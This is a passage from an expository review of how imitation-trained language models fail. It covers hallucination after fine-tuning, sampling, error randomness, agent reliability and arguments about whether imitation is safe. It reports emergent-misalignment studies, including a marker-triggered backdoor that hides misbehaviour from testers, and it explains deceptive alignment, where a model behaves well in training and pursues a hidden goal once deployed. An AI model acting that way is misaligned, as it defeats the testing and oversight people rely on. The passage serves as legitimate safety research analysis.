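Newer experiments confirm that fine-tuning on new facts can damage old ones, but they cast doubt on the explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier test in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They also tested the models on other facts that the models had reliably known before fine-tuning. On these, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy rose to 93% in the first passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

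Kaplan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on new facts causes errors mainly through interference, meaning that the new facts overwrite old ones that the network stores in a similar way. They made up new facts and varied the names in them. When the names resembled real ones, such as an invented city called Bergadena, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random strings of letters and digits, it lost almost none of its existing knowledge, even after a million new facts. If the main cause were a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of names should have done similar harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that the answers in newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

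This is good evidence about why models forget facts they once knew. It is weaker evidence about questions whose answers the model never knew, which are the ones Gao and Schulman had in mind. The experiments by Kang and colleagues are more relevant to those. The model may also treat questions about random strings as a separate kind, so that a habit learned on them does not spread to questions about ordinary names.

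Interference has a practical remedy. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalized the model for moving away from the copy's probabilities while it learned the new facts. Accuracy on old facts then fell by about 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned almost as many new ones. The problem was smaller on Alpaca, a more typical fine-tuning dataset, where ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5% and the remedy raised it to 85.2%.

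None of these studies asked people the same questions, so the models' rates of invention cannot be compared with a human rate. The demonstrations in these experiments contained no false answers, so the models did not learn to invent facts by copying people who bluff, as people do in exams.

### Unlikely words in long texts

Invented facts arise when the model spreads its probability over many plausible answers. A model also gives a little probability to words that make no sense in context. Suppose its vocabulary has 50,000 words and it gives each unsuitable one a probability of one in 50 million. Together, the unsuitable words have a probability of about 0.1%, which adds only 0.001 nats of log loss per word.

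If each word independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 words has about a 10% chance of containing at least one wrong word, and a text of 1,000 words has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000). People delete many of their wrong words, but the model's stay in the text and can lead to further errors, as a robot's mistakes can.

The usual fix is *truncated sampling*, which sets the probability of the least likely words to zero before the software picks one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version, nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The software ranks the words by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level, such as 90%, and rescales those probabilities to total 100%. For example, after "The cat slept on the", a model might give "chair" 50%, "sofa"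 30%, "bed" 12% and "piano" 4%, with the last 4% spread over thousands of other words. At a level of 90%, the software keeps only "chair", "sofa" and "bed", which total 92%.

Truncation removes the nonsense but also the word "piano", which people would have written once in 25 times. Even if the model's probabilities were perfect, a 95% cutoff could exclude up to 50 of every 1,000 words that people write. The truncated model produces better text, but its log loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some words that people write.

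Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe a model's probabilities as a mixture of the true distribution and a small amount of probability spread over all words, which protects the model from infinite loss. Truncation is meant to remove this added probability, but it can also remove plausible words. They found that after the word "Donald" at the start of a document, nucleus sampling could remove every continuation except "Trump". Their method lowers the probability cutoff when many continuations are plausible and raises it when few are.

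Truncation does little to stop a model from inventing facts. If a model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, nucleus sampling at 95% keeps 347 of them, nearly all of them wrong. Always taking the most probable date doesn't help either, because the model then gives the same false date every time.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In all these cases, the model fails at the task it was trained on, but fine-tuning can also change how it behaves on tasks the examples didn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original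 GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is the fairer estimate because the researchers hadn't picked those questions for their striking results.

The control experiments help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know about the marker would have found nothing wrong.

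The control involving a computer security class is the most informative, because the assistant wrote insecure code equally often in both datasets, but only one produced a broadly harmful model. The loss during fine-tuning depends only on the probability the model assigns to the code in the examples. Many changes to the network would raise that probability, including one that makes the model worse at security and one that makes it generally hostile to users. These changes fit the examples about equally well but have different effects on the model's other responses, which the loss does not measure. The outcome then depends on what the network had already learned and which change training reaches most easily.

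Other groups have found the same effect with other data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*) fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) linked the misalignment to a pattern of internal activity associated with the voice of a fictional villain. They also reversed the effect by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples, so the change may be shallow.

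Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated, 19th-century names for bird species. It then often behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. Training on modern bird names did not have this effect. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless facts about a person's life and tastes, which together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to answer as Hitler on other subjects.

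A person who learned a list of old bird names would not start to think that the telegraph was a recent invention. But for a model that has learned to predict text by many authors, the names are strong evidence about who is writing and when, because text that uses them mostly dates from the 19th century. The demonstrations were also not records of particular people at work, since the insecure code, for instance, came from another language model. The results therefore show how far a model can depart from its examples, but not how often it departs from a human demonstrator.

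## How repeatable and how human-like language-model errors are

The best-known chatbots are hard to use as evidence about imitation, because their developers train them to predict human text and then reward them for good answers. To find out what each stage contributes, researchers would have to put the same questions many times to several versions of one model: the *base model*, which only predicts text, the version fine-tuned on examples, and the version that has also had reinforcement learning. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, but they compared the three only on accuracy. They measured repeatability only for the reasoning versions.

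*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models at different stages of training. Models trained with reinforcement learning performed better on unfamiliar prompts than models fine-tuned only on examples, and their answers were much less varied. A chatbot that has also had reinforcement training may therefore be more repeatable than one trained only by imitation. This is only a hint, because the study measured variety in summaries rather than in errors.

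### How much of the error is random

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the error of its average answer over many runs, and *variance* measures how widely the separate runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from scatter:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = (variance summed over all questions) / (error summed over all questions)

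The formula is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where automatic tests check the model's code. Suppose the code passes a certain test with probability *p*. A pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the target is 1. The average result is *p*, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Their sum is 1 − *p*, the failure rate. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this sum, which equals *p*.

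A model that passes every test 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9, while one that always fails the same tenth of the tests scores 0. The measure describes the failures but not their number, which makes some comparisons with the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, (2*p* − 1)², odd.

| Chance of success on every test | Consistency score (1 = fully consistent) | Error-incoherence (0 = fully consistent) |
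|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

As the model improves from 50% to 99%, it becomes more consistent by the consistency score but less consistent by error-incoherence. The consistency score is useful for predicting whether the next run will go like the last one, and error-incoherence for judging whether running a failed task again is likely to help.

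### Longer reasoning, more scatter

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all released in 2025, along with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), and questions such as whether the model would mind being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and knowledge questions, they varied the prompt by using ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set, so the variation in answers is partly due to irrelevant changes in the prompt.

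The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their error. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though accuracy was about the same. Differences between questions can't explain this gap, but a model may also write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Giving models a higher reasoning limit, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

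On easy questions, a smaller share of errors was random in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy and did not appear in the Llama 3 family. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the fall on easy questions. The calculation assumes that every key is right, so a model that consistently gives the correct answer where the key is wrong appears to make a perfectly consistent mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of the counted errors as real mistakes become rarer.

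When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Similarly, a vote among chess players removes random blunders but keeps shared ones. An agent can't average its actions this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

These results support the claim that failures become less repeatable as models reason longer. They are not evidence that models fail more often than people do, or that they make different kinds of errors.

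### An imitator of a simple program

One experiment in the same paper does isolate imitation. The demonstrator was a short program that walks down a mathematical surface shaped like a stretched bowl in steps of equal length. Networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned from 20,000 of its walks to predict each step as a string of digits. They then generated their own 2,048-step walks from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks did better, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose with size.

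Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger imitators learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions. There are two reasons for caution. First, the networks always took their most probable output, so a second walk from the same point would have followed the same path. The variance must therefore come from the different starting points, which makes it a poor measure of repeatability. Second, the demonstrator's steps never get shorter, so it can't come to rest at the bottom of the bowl and presumably steps back and forth across the lowest point. Even a perfect copy would then finish scattered around the bottom with hardly any bias, and would score as highly incoherent. Some of the rise in incoherence could therefore reflect larger networks copying the demonstrator more closely.

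### Impressions of people and a retest

The human comparison in *The Hot Mess of AI* is a survey of impressions. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well each entity's behavior fits a single consistent goal. Entities that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. With only 11 raters and no record of errors, the survey can't show whether a model's mistakes are more random than a person's.

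*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a more useful measurement. Seventy people answered everyday reasoning questions, such as where a city is relative to someone who was facing it and then turned right. Later in the session, they retook the questions they had got wrong. Their second answers agreed moderately with their first, and the agreement varied by type of question. So people's errors, like those of the models, are partly stable and partly random. Because the retest covered only missed questions and some people may have remembered their first answers, these figures can't be compared with an error-incoherence score.

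### Objections to the measure

Several posts on the forum LessWrong criticized the paper soon after it appeared. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity switch between that meaning and the everyday one. The table above supports this, since a model that succeeds 99% of the time scores as almost wholly incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed in a reply that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent.

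*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the results can't establish the conclusion because they also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the trend with reasoning length but argues that the single number combines at least three mechanisms, each with its own cause and remedy.

These points don't overturn the trend, but the conclusion Hägele and colleagues draw from it is less well supported. They infer that future systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, they believe that none of their tasks had a seriously misspecified training objective, and they warn that where one exists, the consistent part of the error could come to dominate. Their experiments therefore gave this kind of error little opportunity to appear.

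### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Newer models are far more accurate on simple questions, but they still do not answer them correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model got all four questions right in all four attempts.

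That drop is smaller than it would be if errors struck at random. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. If it instead got every answer wrong in some families and every answer right in the rest, it would get all 16 right in 97% of families. The observed figure lies between the two, so a minority of families must account for a large share of the errors. But the top five solved every family at least once, so they did not always fail even in those families.

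Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt. The best models scored higher on a single try, even though the selection of questions favored people. An original question was included only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly and at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong at least once.

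People's repeatability is unknown, because there is no record of people answering all 16 questions in a family. At 90.8% accuracy on single questions, they would get all 16 right 21% of the time if their slips were random and 91% of the time if their slips were confined to certain families. The models got all 16 right 85.8% of the time, which falls inside that range, so people might be either more or less reliable than the models.

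The models' errors have a recognizable pattern. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the exam's 544 questions include an image. Visual perception mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, so the models must have erred at least about twice as often on those questions as on the rest. They misjudged positions and directions (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%), which people also do. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions where a model's failure would look absurd, so the exam can show that bizarre failures exist but not what share of a model's failures are bizarre.

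### Reliability when models act

Models that use tools can fail in ways other than giving a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency score appears in the table above, divide the reliability of such agents into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics.

- **Consistency** covers whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks each time, and also whether it takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money.
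- **Robustness** is the share of its usual accuracy that the agent keeps when a tool times out, when a database returns its fields in a different order, or when the user words the request differently. An agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks under all conditions gets a perfect 1, because the score ignores how good the agent was to begin with.
- **Predictability** compares the agent's stated confidence with the outcome. The penalty is the squared difference, so failing at 90% confidence costs 0.81 and failing at 50% costs 0.25.
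- **Safety** combines how often the agent breaks a rule, such as one against deleting data, with how much harm results. It does not count toward the overall score.

Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little, and the major developers' models had similar scores. This is good evidence that more capable models are not automatically more repeatable or predictable. But there is no human comparison, because no employee handled the same requests five times. A person would probably not be confused by a reordered list of fields. If that is right, such failures support the claim that models fail in different situations from people. Human consistency is harder to guess, since an office worker's decisions can depend on the time of day.

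### How success falls as tasks get longer

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple description of agents' failures in his essay *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, an organization that tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and measures the length of each by how long it takes a skilled person. Ord found that the results fit a constant risk of failure for every minute of task length. If *h* is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

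2^(−*t*/*h*).

With a half-life of one hour, the agent succeeds on 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Success would fall this way if a long task were a chain of steps and a mistake at any step made the whole task fail, as in the worst case for imitation described in the section on robots. In the same data, people's success fell more slowly on long tasks than the formula predicts. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would be consistent with robots' failure to recover from a slip.

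However, the human curve is weak evidence. METR mostly sets a task's length by how long successful people took, so length and success are measured from the same attempts. People also give up on long tasks for reasons that don't apply to an agent, such as boredom or pay.

Later results fit Ord's formula less well. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. If the risk per minute were constant, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The model failed more often on short tasks than the formula predicts, and its success declined more gradually after that. One explanation is that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on. Another is that the model handles some kinds of task reliably at any length and is bad at others even when they are short, which would make its failures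 more repeatable than the formula suggests. A curve that averages over tasks can't separate these explanations, but running each task many times could.

### A model trained to choose as people do

Developers train chatbots to give right answers, so chatbots are a poor test of whether a language model can reproduce human error. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried this directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, was better than specialized psychological models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. Most of these tests were open-loop, meaning that the model received a person's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. In a few experiments Centaur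 also generated whole runs by itself, and its performance resembled people's.

Critics then tested Centaur under other conditions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (*Centaur: A model without a theory*, 2025) found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Liu and Ding (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, 2025) replaced an experiment's instructions with an order to always choose a particular option. People would have obeyed, but Centaur still tended to make the choices that participants had made under the original instructions.

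Both tests concern the kind of failure. Centaur lacked the limit on remembering digits that every person has, and it repeated a learned pattern where any attentive person would have followed the instruction. It was built to copy human choices, including bad ones, and it copied them well in experiments like those in its training data. Forgetting digits is among the most regular human failures, so if a model doesn't reproduce it in an unfamiliar test, there is little reason to trust the model to reproduce rarer ones accurately.

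### Simulated respondents who agree too much

Survey researchers have found a language model's answers to be less varied than people's, the opposite of erratic. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as particular Americans from a large election survey and to rate political and social groups from 0 to 100. Its average ratings were close to the real respondents', but its individual ratings were less spread out, so a pollster who relied on them would find too few people with unusual views. The relationships between respondents' characteristics and their opinions also often differed from those in the real data.

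Later training is a more likely source of this narrowing than imitation, since a model trained on log loss does best when it reproduces the full spread of human answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that an OpenAI model trained with human feedback expressed over 99% approval of President Biden when the American public was divided. Models trained only to predict text gave less one-sided answers.

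ChatGPT's answers were unstable as well as low in variety. Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in wording shifted the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt produced significantly different results over three months. Within one batch, the simulated respondents were more uniform than real people, but the whole batch could change for reasons that would hardly affect a human sample.

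## The argument that imitating humans is safe

A crash or a dropped cup can come from a single mistake. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider a far larger harm. They argue that an advanced AI system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did.
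2. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

This conclusion covers only extinction. The broader claim, that a system which imitates humans is about as safe as a human, is true only if the third premise also holds for ordinary accidents. Much of the evidence in earlier sections suggests that it doesn't. In the roundabout simulator, for instance, the imitation network crashed far too often until its developers corrected it.

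### Counterarguments about hidden goals

Cohen and Hutter devote most of their paper to six counterarguments by other writers. In most of these, some component of the imitator pursues its own goal and takes over the system's behavior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised two objections to this argument. In 2008 he argued that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that the component making these choices might seek control of the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this component has only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of its effects ends when that computation ends, so it has no reason to plan for effects outside it. In 2023 Yudkowsky pointed out that a system able to simulate a person making plans must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. An AI agent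 does carry out some of the plans it predicts, such as sending an email that a person would send, but these are a person's plans and have a person's limits.

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a very powerful predictor could make errors that appear only at critical moments. Such a predictor would consider many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Under that explanation, the data would look human until a moment when a deliberate "mistake" would give those beings power, and a predictor that took the explanation seriously would reproduce the mistake. Cohen and Hutter reply that this explanation has to describe both the beings and the range of worlds they choose to imitate, so leaving out the beings gives a simpler explanation, with no deliberate mistakes. Christiano considers it possible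 rather than likely that his argument is correct for the systems people will actually build.

In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a language model comes to treat its own text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless someone deliberately starts such a story. They add that even then, a human author can't write a plan for taking over the world that would work, so an imitation of that author can't either. Their argument is convincing for takeover, but it doesn't apply to harms that people know how to cause, such as giving dangerous advice, as the models fine-tuned on insecure code did.

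### Planning without human limits

The remaining two counterarguments are the most relevant to rare failures. Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because human decisions come partly from planning, a flexible model trained to copy them should learn something close to a planning process, though not exactly the right one. If the person plans only a limited time ahead, or wants only a limited amount of something, the model might learn the process without that limit, and such a planner could be dangerous. Krueger is unsure how much this matters and notes that the errors may be harmless.

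Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data rule out an unlimited planner. Even thorough human effort, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. A model that predicts human behavior in most situations and optimal behavior in a few special ones would also be needlessly complicated.

This works well against a planner that differs from people in everyday situations, but less well when the records don't show the limit of how far ahead people plan. If every recorded task takes less than a week, a planner that looks one year ahead and a planner that looks ahead forever may predict the same actions, and the unlimited one may be simpler to describe. More records of ordinary tasks would not distinguish the two. The robot demonstrations had the same problem, since they were compatible with two opposite corrections.

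### Good behavior that lasts only through training

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described what they call *deceptive alignment*. Applied to imitation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training produces a network with a component that pursues some goal and represents the fact that training changes the network's parameters.
2. During training, this component makes the network imitate people accurately, so that training leaves the component as it is.
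3. Once the network is in use, the component pursues its goal instead.

This network and an honest imitator have the same training loss, because they give the same outputs on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues say only that such a network might arise. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, but Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any kind of training.

One of Cohen and Hutter's two objections is that training selects the component only for its contribution to the current prediction, so it would have no need to represent a world that continues after the next parameter update, or to identify itself with something in that world. This objection seems weaker for a model trained on internet text, which includes many descriptions of how developers train and deploy language models. The component would still have to connect those descriptions with its own outputs.

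Cohen and Hutter also object that if a component's only job in training is to approve the imitation, a constant "yes" could do the same job. Training would tend to put the component's parameters to better use, and the component would gradually lose the ability to pursue its goal. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. A network can also keep a dormant behavior. For example, the insecure-code model misbehaved only in response to a marker. However, its training examples had included the marker, so that experiment doesn't show that copying ordinary people would produce anything similar.

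### What "imitates well" has to mean

The third premise can be in doubt even if none of these stories is true. If "imitates well" means that the system never does anything a human would not do, the conclusion follows immediately. But ordinary training can't establish that a system meets this standard, because log loss barely penalizes rare behavior that no human would show.

The second premise doesn't solve this problem. Anyone could distinguish the imitator from a human once it had started to take over the world. Preventing the takeover would require detecting a difference earlier, during training, in recorded situations where the two might act alike. No records show how a person acts when a takeover would succeed. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano makes the related point that if a system can't imitate a person exactly, its behavior depends on how it approximates that goal, which the word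 "imitation" doesn't specify.

### Accidents and takeovers

Nevertheless, an imitator is probably less likely to take over the world than to crash a car. A crash may require only one wrong action that nobody corrects in time, whereas taking control of humanity would require a long series of skillful actions while people tried to stop it. Random errors would almost never produce such a series, just as random keystrokes almost never produce a working program.

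Most of the failures in earlier sections, such as illegal chess moves and unexplained stops on clear roads, are failures of competence. They are strong reasons to worry about accidents, but weak evidence that an imitator would pursue a harmful goal over weeks or months.

However, some very large harms take only a few actions. A system that controls the valves of a chemical plant could cause a disaster with one wrong command, without having any goal. The difficulty of carrying out a long plan therefore protects us less as an imitator controls more equipment of this kind.

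### Ten unlikely steps

The defense can be put in numbers. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten separate departures from human behavior, each with a probability of one in a thousand. If they are independent, the probability of all ten is

(10⁻³)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

At a trillion attempts a day, the expected wait for a catastrophe would still be more than 10¹⁵ years. Even an imitator that departed from human behavior once in every thousand decisions would be extremely safe in this respect.

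This calculation relies heavily on the departures being independent. If they aren't, the probability of all ten is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the same rule to express an agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as a product, without assuming its steps are independent. If the first departure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring but makes each later one 90% likely, all ten occur about once in 2,600 attempts.

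Even a very rare shared cause can have a large effect. Suppose one episode in a million contains an unfamiliar input that raises the probability of each departure to 50%. In all other episodes, the departures remain independent, each with a probability of one in a thousand.

| How the ten departures are related | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Independent, except that one episode in a million makes each 50% likely | about 1 in a billion |
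| Each is 90% likely once the previous ones have happened | about 1 in 2,600 |
| They always happen together | 1 in 1,000 |

The unfamiliar input makes the catastrophe about 10²¹ times as likely, but a tester who counted departures one at a time would not notice, because the average rate of each departure rises only from 0.1% to 0.10005%.

Earlier sections contain several possible shared causes, such as the marker in the insecure-code experiment and the chance slowing that makes a simulated car more likely to stop. Similarly, a sentence typical of a malicious author makes a language model more likely to write others like it. A hidden goal of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe would also be a shared cause, and it would supply the competence that random errors lack. The figure of 10⁻³⁰ holds only if there is no hidden goal, so it can't be used as an argument against one.

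### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Failures can also be related across systems. If each of a thousand people and each of a thousand copies of one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure on a given day, both groups average one failure a day.

If the people fail independently, there will be ten or more failures on about one day in nine million. If the copies all receive the same inputs and fail on the same ones, there will be no failures on 999 days out of a thousand and a thousand failures on the remaining day. A hospital could cover for one absent doctor every day, but not for all of its doctors on one day.

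Real groups lie between these extremes. A snowstorm or a false rumor can make many people err at once. Copies of a model don't always err together, because they usually face different situations and sampling adds some randomness. But a software update or a change in a common data format can reach every copy on the same day. Training several models separately may not help much, since the five robot policies in an earlier section tended to make the same wrong move. One advantage of correlated errors is that a single fix can correct every copy.

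Many safety rules take human patterns of failure for granted:

- **Licensing.** A driving test covers only a small sample of situations. It works because a person who can merge and park safely can nearly always recognize an overturned truck as well. Nobody has shown that these abilities go together in a model.
- **Rest.** Limits on working hours exist because tired people make more mistakes. A model doesn't get tired, but no comparable rule keeps it away from inputs it handles badly.
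- **Supervision.** A supervisor can often act on warning signs, such as a driver's near-crashes. A model may give no warning before a small change defeats it, like the driving policy that failed at a construction site without traffic cones.
- **Second checks.** If two people each miss an error 1% of the time, independently, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. Two copies of one model may both miss it once in 100.

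A model trained to imitate humans could get past safeguards designed for people and cause more harm than people do, even if its average failure rate is the same as theirs.

### An imitator that asks for help

Average training loss does not limit how much more likely a failure is under the model than under the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator that does have such a limit, provided it can ask the demonstrator what to do.

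The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act, and considers only the models whose weight is high enough. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator instead.

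Suppose the imitator takes three models of a driver seriously.

| | Yellow light | Overturned truck ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking in the three models | 65%, 70%, 75% | 5%, 60%, 98% |
| Probability of driving on in the three models | 35%, 30%, 25% | 95%, 40%, 2% |
| Imitator brakes without asking | 65% | 5% |
| Imitator drives on without asking | 25% | 2% |
| Imitator asks the driver | 10% | 93% |

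The imitator mostly acts by itself when the models agree and mostly asks the driver to choose when they don't. If one of the three models is correct, the chance that the imitator takes a given action by itself is never higher than the chance that the driver would take it. At each decision, an action is therefore at most 1 + *q* times as likely as it would be under the driver, where *q* is the chance of asking. No action becomes more than twice as likely, and an action that the driver would never take has a probability of zero. These ratios multiply over many decisions, however, so a useful limit on a whole run requires the imitator to ask less and less often.

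Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove three results about this. Let *w* be the prior weight of the correct model, *A* the number of available actions, and α the cutoff that determines which models the imitator considers.

1. With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the correct model stays among those the imitator takes seriously forever.
2. The cubes of the chances of asking, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most *s* = *A*(24/*w* + 12)/α³. The imitator may never stop asking entirely, but it must ask less and less often.
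3. Suppose a bad event has probability *p* within *t* steps when the demonstrator acts. The probability that it happens when the imitator acts, while the correct model stays in the group, is at most *t*²*s* / [ln *x* − 3 ln ln(1 + *x*^(1/3))]³, where *x* = *t*²*s*/(27*p*).

The last bound falls to zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a prior weight (*w*) of 1% for the correct model, a cutoff (α) of 0.01%, and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 100% only if *p* is smaller than about 10 to the power of minus 7.3 million. In practice, it therefore protects only against events that the demonstrator would never cause, which might include human extinction but do not include ordinary car crashes. There is also up to a 1% chance (α/*w*) that the correct model drops out and the protection fails.

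The limit on asking is just as loose. With the same numbers, it would let the imitator ask at every step for the first 4.8 quadrillion steps. The imitator asked far less often in a small test, where it stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients and had about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

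In that test, the list of models included the correct one. The theorems also assume this, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. The cutoff also has to be well below *w*, and nobody knows *w* for a real person. If α stays at a fixed fraction of *w*, the limit on asking grows with the fourth power of 1/*w*. If it takes even 100 bits to pick out the right model of a person, *w* is about 10⁻³⁰ and *s* is about 10¹²⁸.

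The argument also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chooses it. The demonstrator has to be available too, which is hard to arrange when a car has one second to react. Computation is another obstacle, because no known method can track the weights of all plausible models of a person. A small group of trained networks could be used instead, but they may all be wrong in the same way.

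Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid this computation by assuming that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. The agent can then ask the mentor for help when nothing it has seen is similar enough. They prove that even under this assumption, any agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, an agent can ask less and less often while its added risk falls to zero.

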